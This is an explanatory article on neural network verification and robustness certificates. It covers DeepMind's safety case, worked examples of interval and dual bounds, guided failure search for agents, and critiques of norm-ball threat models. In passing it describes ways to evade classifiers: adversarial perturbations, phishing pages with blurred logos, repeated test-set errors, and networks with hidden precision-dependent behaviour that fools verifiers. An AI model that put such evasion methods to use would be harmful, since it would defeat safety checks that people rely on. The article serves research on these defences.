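# Did norm-bounded robustness certificates address the safety concerns behind neural network verification?

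## What a robustness certificate proves

Neural network verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a network's outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. The requirement and the set together are called a specification. Between about 2018 and 2021, DeepMind and other research groups presented this work as a contribution to AI safety, arguing that ordinary tests miss rare failures. Most of the specifications they proved required an image classifier's answer to stay the same when someone alters the image by less than a small, fixed amount. A proof of this kind is called a robustness certificate. Researchers have disagreed about whether these certificates addressed the safety concerns behind the work, and the disagreement depends a good deal on what a certificate states and omits.

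### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An image classifier built from a neural network takes in the brightness of every pixel as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes these scores in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and then applies a simple function to every sum. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

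The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the other classes. As long as the margin is above zero, the network's answer stays the same, because no other class scores higher.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a tiny change to an image can cause a large change in the margin, contrary to the natural assumption at the time. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label to x + r. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet classified every altered copy as an ostrich. They named these inputs adversarial examples, a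 term that now covers any input designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles another input.

Perturbations (changes made to an input) can cause far more errors when they are chosen by search than when they are random. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits, so strong that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about sixteen times smaller, but chosen by search, reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images, so the fault was not specific to one model.

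This paper usually gets credit for the discovery, as it does in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, described a similar attack from a computer security perspective. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. A weighted sum over thousands of pixels can change a lot if every pixel shifts slightly in the harmful direction. The paper also gave a fast method for producing adversarial examples.

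DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph of a three-toed sloth a sloth and an altered copy a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. No pixel differs between the two images by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). That is about 2/255, or two steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

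### The certificate as a formula

To prove that no such copy of an image exists, researchers must first define which copies count. They do this with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input x. For an input with only two numbers, the l∞ ball is a square and the l2 ball is a circle.

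The difference between the l∞ and l2 balls grows with the number of pixels. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. The l∞ ball of radius ε includes images in which every pixel has changed by ε, and these are a straight-line distance of ε√784, or 28ε, from the original. An l2 ball of radius ε excludes these images but still allows a single pixel to change by ε. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

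Write m(x′) for the margin at an altered input x′, measured for the class that the network chose at x. The robustness certificate is a proof of this statement:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, m(x′) > 0.

The double bars stand for whichever norm is in use. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, recasts the statement as a minimisation problem, which is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the ball and check whether it exceeds zero. Recent work keeps the same formulation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls the property "local robustness". It is local because the formula refers to the neighbourhood of one x.

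### Testing and verification

Testing means running the system on particular inputs and looking for failures. For robustness, the tester runs an attack, a search through the norm ball for an input that makes the margin negative. One such input, called a counterexample, refutes the specification. An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. As Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, whereas a security guarantee requires knowing that at most n exist.

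An attack can miss a misclassified image that an exhaustive search finds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network, a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. A standard attack followed the network's gradients towards lower margins for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a "two".

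Verification tries to prove that the ball contains no counterexamples. The idea comes from the study of ordinary programs, where a proof shows that if the inputs satisfy one condition, the outputs satisfy another. It carries over because a network of the kind described above is, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) puts it, a program without loops. The ball contains far too many points to check one by one, so a verifier has to prove the property for all of them together.

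### A worked example

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let it have two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5),

and let class A score h1 + 0.2 and class B score h2. The margin of A over B is then

m = h1 − h2 + 0.2.

At the input (0.6, 0.2), the hidden units are h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.3, so m = 0.3 and the network's answer is A. If each coordinate can change by up to ε in either direction, the possible inputs form the l∞ ball of radius ε around (0.6, 0.2). How large can ε be before the answer can change?

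Interval bound propagation, the method that Gowal and colleagues used, replaces every number in the computation with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. The sum x1 − x2 sits at 0.4, and each of its two inputs can shift it by ε, so it lies between 0.4 − 2ε and 0.4 + 2ε. By the same reasoning x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.3 − 2ε and 0.3 + 2ε. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the range of its output. For ε up to 0.15 neither range drops below zero and ReLU changes nothing. The lowest margin compatible with these ranges pairs the smallest h1 with the largest h2:

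(0.4 − 2ε) − (0.3 + 2ε) + 0.2 = 0.3 − 4ε.

This is positive for every ε below 0.075, so the calculation is a certificate up to that radius. It covers infinitely many inputs and takes only a few additions. On a full-sized network, it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bound is also too pessimistic. The smallest h1 requires x1 at the bottom of its range and the largest h2 requires x1 at the top, and x1 cannot be in both places. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls interval arithmetic "non-relational" for this reason: it keeps a range for each unit but no record of how units that share inputs move together. With the link restored, x1 cancels. While both hidden units are positive,

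m = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7 − 2x2.

The margin depends only on x2, whose worst value is 0.2 + ε, so the smallest margin in the ball is 0.3 − 2ε. The true limit on ε is therefore 0.15, twice the radius that the intervals could certify. For any larger ε, the ball contains counterexamples. At ε = 0.2, for example, it contains (0.6, 0.4), where h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0.5 and m = −0.1, so the network outputs B.

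| ε | Lower bound from intervals | True smallest margin | Do the intervals certify? | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | no | no |

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Interval bound propagation is sound because its lower bound never exceeds the true smallest margin, so a positive bound guarantees a positive margin. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Interval bound propagation is incomplete because at ε = 0.1 the property is true but the method cannot prove it. The negative bound alone does not distinguish this case from ε = 0.2, where the network does fail.

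Attacks have the opposite defect, because they can miss counterexamples. At ε = 0.16 the counterexamples in the example fill about 3% of the ball, so ten random points would miss them all about 73% of the time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that an attack can be treated as a verifier that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such a verifier would be complete by their definition, because it would accept every true property, but it would also accept some false ones.

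### What exact answers cost

A complete verifier for the small network would check whether the input to each ReLU can change sign within the ball. At ε = 0.1 neither input can, so the network is linear there and its minimum is easy to compute. At ε = 0.2 the input to h2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If that input is negative, h2 is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. If it is positive, the formula 0.7 − 2x2 applies and the margin reaches −0.1. The two cases cover the whole ball, so the minimum margin is −0.1. This procedure is called branch and bound when the verifier tries a quickly computed bound on each case before splitting it further.

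Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so fifty undecided units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues, whose solver *Reluplex* (2017) was an early complete method, proved the problem NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Li and colleagues estimate that complete verifiers can in practice handle networks of around 10,000 units, or around 100,000 if the networks were trained to be easy to verify.

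That last condition explains how interval bound propagation came to matter despite being so loose. Gowal and colleagues used the interval bound during training, so the network learned weights for which the bound was nearly exact. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, intervals alone gave an error of 68.44% at ε = 8/255, and a much slower exact solver gave 67.96%. The looseness in the worked example therefore comes from that network as much as from the method.

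Randomised smoothing is another method, and it works on larger networks. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added to each and takes the most common answer. That answer cannot change within an l2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) around the input, where σ is the spread of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and must exceed one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. The guarantee covers the vote, not a single run of the network, and has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and sets that chance at 0.1%.

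Verifiers' soundness guarantees assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by differences in precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions correctly. An attacker has to plant that behaviour deliberately, so the finding does not make ordinary certificates worthless, but it does mean that their proofs cover the deployed network only approximately.

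### Verified accuracy

A certificate covers one image, so researchers compare classifiers by verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies for a given ε. This measure is conservative because it counts undecided images as failures. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a simpler method if time ran out, and recorded the image as open to attack if that also failed.

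Accuracy under attack can overestimate robustness, since a failed attack may have missed a counterexample, so the true figure lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 79.21% accuracy on unaltered images. At ε = 2/255, its accuracy is 68.39% under a strong suite of attacks and 65.08% by proof. The share of images that are robust at that radius is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%, a range narrow enough to be informative.

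The gap can also be very large. Melis and colleagues trained a companion network on adversarial examples alone, with no proof-based term in its training. It withstood the attacks on 72.41% of the images, more than the certified network did. Yet their complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The network may well be robust on most of them, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable amount of computing time.

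The standard figures for verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 have improved more at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, verified accuracy rose from 50.02% in Gowal and colleagues' 2018 results to 65.08% in 2026. At 8/255, it rose from 32.04% to 35.84% for ReLU networks, and to 40.39% for SortNet, a specialised design. Plain interval bound propagation with better tuning already reaches 35.28% at 8/255, so new methods account for little of the small gain for ReLU networks.

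Certified networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The network with 35.84% verified accuracy classifies 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, against 73.55% for its adversarially trained counterpart. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the standard performance of the best certified networks as "still far from ideal". Because designers can trade one kind of accuracy for the other, Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single pair of accuracy figures is weak evidence about a training method and that comparisons should cover the full range of trade-offs.

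### What the formula leaves out

Because the formula begins with a particular x, each certificate covers only a small region around that input, however good the verifier is. Certificates for 10,000 test images imply nothing about a photograph that someone takes tomorrow. One could run the verifier on the new photograph, but not in advance on every photograph a system will meet, because, as Goodfellow and Papernot note, nobody can list all future natural inputs.

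A certificate also covers only one kind of change. Albarghouthi shows a handwritten seven beside two altered versions, one brighter and one with a stray dot in the corner, and any reader sees a seven in all three. If the brightening adds 0.1 to every pixel, the result lies on the edge of an l∞ ball of radius 0.1. The dot changes at least one pixel from black to nearly white, a change close to 1, so that image is far outside the ball. Under the l2 norm, the brightening is the larger change, with length 2.8, while a one-pixel dot has length at most 1. Neither norm was designed to match what a person considers a small change. Researchers keep the radius ε small because people agree that everything within a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The region over which a good classifier's answer should stay constant is presumably larger and far less regular.

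Finally, the formula requires the answer to stay constant, but not to be correct. It compares the network's answer at x′ with its answer at x, so it needs no definition of a sloth, which is a large part of why it can be proved. A network that classifies a sloth as a race car throughout the ball satisfies it. Verified accuracy excludes such cases because a person has already labelled the test images. For an unlabelled image in use, a certificate can establish only that the answer is stable.

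## DeepMind's case for verification as safety work

The DeepMind researchers who produced such certificates argued that AI systems in high-stakes uses need guarantees about their worst-case behaviour, and that robustness to small perturbations was a well-defined property on which to develop the methods. They did not claim that a stable answer on one image makes a system safe. They made their case in papers, a blog post, an interview and talks, starting from a problem with ordinary testing.

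### Rare failures and average-case tests

Developers usually train a system on one set of examples and measure its average performance on another. A system can perform well on average and still have a failure that is rare but very harmful. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. If one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, the car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. A company that tests the car by ordinary driving needs at least that many miles to be reasonably confident that it meets this standard. In general, showing that a failure rate is below p takes at least 1/p trials.

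Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, did not think that developers could rely on such failures staying hidden. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, a podcast interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that "nature will find your bug or the adversary will find your bug" (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). The concern therefore included accidents as well as attacks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, the abstract of a 2021 talk by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of Kohli's team, describes formal verification as a remedy for failures that arise when a network is used in an environment that differs from its training environment. Such differences include a much wider class of changes than a norm ball contains.

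Others had called for proofs earlier. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) listed verification among the research needed to make AI systems robust. In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot argued that testing on natural inputs is enough for traditional applications, but security requires verification on the unusual inputs an attacker might send. They wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." The first verifier they describe handled networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units.

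In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team published *Building safe artificial intelligence*, which divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification concerns whether the task designers set matches what people want. Robustness concerns whether the system stays within safe limits when conditions change or someone attacks it, and assurance concerns whether people can monitor and control it while it runs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same categories.

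A norm-ball certificate is a robustness result. Ortega and Maini use "specification" to mean the problem of stating what people want, but in verification a specification is an already written statement that the verifier checks the system against.

### Bugs as departures from a specification

Kohli and colleagues brought the argument together in their March 2019 post. They define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. By this definition, classifying the altered sloth as a race car is a bug in the same sense as a fault in an ordinary program. A robot's breach of a safety constraint and a forecast that contradicts the laws of physics are bugs too. Each can be expressed as a relationship between a network's inputs and outputs, which researchers can try to check mathematically.

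The post sets out three tasks: search for inputs that violate the specification, train the system to satisfy it, and prove that no violations remain. Kohli and colleagues argue that searching is not enough because some image classifiers that appeared robust under weak attacks got essentially nothing right under stronger ones. Training can reduce the number of violations, but only a proof covers every input in the stated set.

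### Searching for failures in agents

DeepMind's work on testing covered image classifiers and also agents, which are systems that choose a sequence of actions. Uesato and colleagues studied agents in two simulated settings. In the first, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, an agent controls a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom, starting from a random standing posture, and fails if the body falls.

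The humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 runs, and in the median case the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Another 300,000 runs of random testing would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. Developers usually test for less time than that, so they could easily conclude that the agent never falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from a starting condition x. The finished agent rarely failed, so they trained the predictor on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They assumed that starting conditions that were hard for the earlier agent would also be hard for the finished one. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one the predictor scored highest, and repeated this until the agent failed.

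| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

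Across five agents, the predictor reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Training it added five minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, so the median reductions in time were smaller, at 27-fold and 61-fold.

The last two rows of the table concern a different task, estimating how often the agent fails to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Testing mostly on hard cases would exaggerate the failure rate, so the method corrects for the way it chose them. It accepts each random starting condition x with probability √f(x), and estimates the failure rate from n accepted runs as

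p̂ = Z × (1/n) × Σ Cₜ/√f(xₜ).

Here Cₜ is 1 if run t ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions. A failure counts for more if the predictor gave its starting condition a low probability of failure, because the method rarely tests such conditions. The estimate is correct on average for any predictor that never outputs zero, but it converges slowly if the predictor is bad. If the predictor's output is too low for some dangerous conditions, a short test will often underestimate the risk, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge.

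The method also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under random testing, so a developer could not use those results to rank them. Guided testing soon found failures in the weak versions, and the version chosen using it was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The approach depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues state that it is insufficient otherwise. If a new kind of failure appeared only at the end of training, the earlier records would contain no examples of it for the predictor to learn from.

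In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched over the layouts of three-dimensional mazes. They found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which agents that matched human performance on average never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different architectures, failed in the same mazes. Kohli and colleagues add that failure remained likely after many of the walls were removed. Ruderman and colleagues presented the work at a workshop on safe machine learning whose title included specification, robustness and assurance.

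These experiments come closer than the image certificates to the failures that motivated the programme. Uesato and colleagues searched only starting conditions that the agent could meet in ordinary operation, and they used the simulator to determine whether the car had crashed or the body had fallen. They did not use a norm ball. But their experiments tested the agents without proving that they were safe.

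### Training networks that a verifier can check

For proofs, DeepMind turned to image classifiers. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with the interval bounds described earlier. For each training image, the bounds give a worst case in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The network then minimises

L = κ × (error on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case scores).

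Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to one half and raises ε. Results were worse without the gradual increase in ε. On a small digit classifier, each pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for the leading earlier method with guarantees.

| Images | ε (l∞) | Best earlier verified accuracy | Gowal and colleagues |
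|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | none | 6.13% |

The certified ImageNet network classified only 15.96% of unaltered images correctly, against 51.16% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, so guessing would achieve 0.1%. The certified network had 1.8 million hidden units, and a complete verifier was too slow to use on it. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that larger networks without guarantees were much more accurate. They presented the work as a step towards "specification-driven ML", in which developers train systems to satisfy stated requirements as well as to fit examples.

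### Proof by bounding the worst violation

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) aimed to verify networks regardless of how they were trained. They turn verification into a search for the largest violation of the specification. For robustness, the violation is a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If its maximum over the norm ball is below zero, the property holds for that wrong class. Finding the exact maximum is generally intractable, so their method computes an upper bound on it, which also proves the property if it is below zero.

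The small network from the previous section shows how this works. At ε = 0.1 the property was true, but interval bounds could not prove it. Write z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 for the inputs to the two hidden units. The violation is

v = ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1) − 0.2.

Within the ball, z1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and z2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Intervals treat these ranges separately and so allow a violation of up to 0.1. The dual method also lets z1 and z2 vary freely, but it adds a term for each equation that they may break:

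L = v + μ1(z1 − x1 + x2) + μ2(z2 − x1 − x2 + 0.5).

The multipliers μ1 and μ2 are numbers the verifier sets. When the values come from running the network on an input, both brackets are zero and L equals v. The maximum of L over all combinations of values, including those the network cannot produce, is therefore at least the true maximum of v. This is called weak duality, and it holds for every choice of multipliers.

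With both multipliers at zero, the bound is 0.1, the same as with intervals. With μ1 = 1 and μ2 = −1, z1 and z2 cancel and L = 2x2 − 0.7. Since x2 is at most 0.3, L is at most −0.1, which proves the property. The bound is also exact here, because the smallest margin in the ball is 0.1.

The verifier doesn't need to find the best multipliers. Setting μ1 = t and μ2 = −t, with t between 0 and 1, gives a bound of 0.1 − 0.2t. At t = 0.75 the bound is −0.05, which is already enough for a proof. Dvijotham and colleagues call the method "anytime" because a user can stop it at any point and still have a valid bound.

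In a deeper network, a second set of multipliers covers the equations for the activation functions, the simple functions that each layer applies to its sums. With these equations included as terms in L, the verifier can easily maximise over each unit separately. It then adjusts the multipliers to lower the total. This adjustment is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. Even the best multipliers may give a bound above the true maximum, so the method is sound but incomplete.

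For ReLU networks, the best bound equals that of an existing method based on linear programming. The main advance was covering other activation functions and other sets of inputs, such as images in which only a limited number of pixels change. With 300 seconds for each image and wrong class, Dvijotham and colleagues obtained nearly exact bounds on networks with smooth activation functions for changes of up to two brightness steps. They also reported the first non-trivial bounds for CIFAR-10, though they described the quality of that model as "rather poor". The paper also includes proofs about properties other than robustness.

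Linear bounds remained weak on most networks that nobody had trained for verification. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, used a tighter relaxation that keeps track of products of pairs of activations, and so of how units vary together. It describes a ReLU with input z and output h by three conditions:

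h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) ≤ 0.

The first two make both factors in the third non-negative, so the third holds only if one factor is zero. Hence h equals the larger of 0 and z. Researchers already knew this formulation, but with standard solvers, doubling the number of neurons multiplied the memory required by 16 and the running time by 64. Dathathri and colleagues again used multipliers, for which any valid choice gives a bound, and made the memory required proportional to the number of neurons.

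On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, verified accuracy rose from 1% with linear programming to 88%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%. The networks had not changed, so most of their apparent weakness came from the verifier. Networks that Gowal and colleagues had trained for verification still had higher verified accuracy at the same radii. But Dathathri and colleagues had practical reasons to avoid special training, since companies often cannot easily change how they train a large production system.

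### Deciding what to prove

DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that most of these proofs covered a narrow property. Kohli and colleagues describe small perturbations, typically of images, as "an excellent testbed" for developing methods of testing, training and verification, but they had only begun to explore properties directly relevant to the real world. They also observe that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and propose that future systems learn specifications from partial human descriptions and from feedback. Dathathri and colleagues likewise cite the difficulty of writing formal specifications as a reason to learn them from data.

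Uesato and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that many recent papers had questioned the practical value of norm-ball robustness. They said researchers had found it hard to move beyond it because, once an attacker can change an image without limit, a person has to judge the correct label. Simulated agents were appealing partly because a simulator can detect failures automatically.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin asked Kohli whether the systems people want to use could be formally verified. Kohli replied that a more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify". He said that checking that a network reproduces its training examples is easy, and that checking that its output stays constant under a stated change is harder but possible. The more critical problem, he said, was deciding what richer properties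 to ask for. For example, a child who is told that a car is a thing with four wheels may also call a scooter a car. People can correct such mistakes because they share concepts, but Kohli did not assume that a machine would share them.

He was more hopeful about the proofs themselves. Engineers have built good tools for determining whether many programs will eventually stop, even though no program can do this for every other program. He also thought some kinds of analysis were easier for neural networks than for ordinary software, because networks consist of a few simple operations repeated many times.

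Kohli argued that his team's work was relevant to more advanced AI because the underlying problems were similar. DeepMind had a separate team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to handle almost any task, and he described it as a sister team that shared techniques with his own. Researchers on current systems talked about consistency with a specification, while researchers on future systems talked about alignment with human values, but he considered these "quite similar" at a basic level. He also rejected the view that safety work holds back progress, comparing safety work to wearing a seatbelt on a drive around the world.

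Kohli did acknowledge that a system with a narrow job needs only a limited specification language, whereas a system able to solve any problem would need a language broad enough for all of them. This difference weakens the argument considerably, because Kohli himself considered specification the harder part of the task. Proof methods might carry over to general systems even if nobody had specified the properties worth proving.

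In a talk on specification-driven machine learning, Chongli Qin, a research scientist on the same team, described how training might target a richer property than robustness to small pixel changes. Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to an image's pixels and trains the network on the result. The method Qin described instead uses a generative model, a network that creates images, to produce the worst change to a feature that should not matter, such as skin tone for a classifier that detects smiles. In that example, the method reduced the accuracy gap between two groups with different skin tones from 33% to 3.8%. This is strong evidence that the approach can work for properties people care about, but the improvement was measured rather than proved, and it depends on how well the generative model represents skin tone.

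Qin was also more cautious than Kohli about the long term. She called long-term risks equally important but said she had less of a professional opinion on them, because near-term problems were concrete enough to express in formulas. She expected that any measure of performance would prove flawed and that developers would discover missing specifications only by deploying systems, at first on a small scale. Small deployments are a sensible way to find ordinary faults, but they may be too short to reveal the failures that originally concerned the programme, which are so severe that even one is unacceptable.

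## The objection that small perturbations are the wrong threat

DeepMind's researchers described small perturbations as a testbed, but many other papers presented robustness to them as protection against real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues disputed that claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), arguing that most defences had addressed abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to establish the norm ball as a measure of robustness in 2014, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

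### The rules that most defences assumed

Gilmer and colleagues treat defence as one side of a game, with rules for what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They found that well over fifty recent papers used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from ordinary data, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the model then gets it wrong. A robustness certificate proves that the attacker cannot win this game from one particular input.

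These rules stop the attacker from choosing the starting input or moving far from it. Many papers justified the limit on distance by saying people would not notice such a small change. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face that limit, and sorted attackers into five classes by which inputs they can submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no person can detect | None found |
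| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | Passing guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

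People who illegally stream a boxing match need viewers to be able to follow the fight, but the viewers are on their side and will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Spammers have even more freedom, because they often draw an image from scratch to carry an advertisement past a filter, so there is no original for it to resemble. In the disguise example, several people are banned from a building and want to get any one of them inside. They can choose who goes and what disguise to wear, as long as the guards see an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.

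Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and could not find a compelling one. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it helps them deny what they did or use the same trick for longer. But if a subtle change fails, they can try an obvious one or start from a different input.

Even if such a system existed, a norm ball would be a poor model of what its attackers could do, since it usually excludes barely noticeable changes such as shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel.

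### Easier attacks on the same systems

Papers on defences often motivated their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either method requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats even a perfect classifier.

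Road signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with signs printed on them. The designers of a self-driving car must therefore make it safe when sign detection fails, whatever the reason. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that those designers would want a classifier that handles small perturbations better but recognises fewer ordinary signs.

The other cases follow the same pattern. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could compute a subtle pattern for a number plate, but it wouldn't help if a person reviews the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would keep the reviewer from reading it too.

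Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) later provided evidence from actual attacks in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's image-based detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month, and the researchers inspected about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Of these, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping. The researchers concluded that the attackers had probably relied on simple tricks and guesswork, but could not rule out computed perturbations. The sample included only uncertain cases, so it would have missed any perturbation good enough to make the detector confident that a page was safe. Still, the study supports the claim that many attackers succeed without staying inside a norm ball.

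### The test set attack

The simplest attack in the paper is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate it with Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People posted its mistakes on Twitter, including some involving a granola bar and a traffic cone, and presumably needed no special expertise to find them.

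If a classifier is wrong on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, an attacker who tries such inputs at random needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. Defences against small perturbations often raise r, which makes this attack easier. Gowal and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 16.66% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. The network they certified at ε = 8/255 misclassified 50.51%, which reduces the average to about two.

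An attacker who can resubmit the same mistake does far more damage. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works through the case of an attacker who can submit m inputs in total and repeats the first mistake for as long as possible. The error rate under attack is then roughly

(m − 1/r)/m.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, the attacker finds a mistake after 50 attempts on average and repeats it 9,950 times. The original mistake brings the total to 9,951 errors, an error rate of 99.51%.

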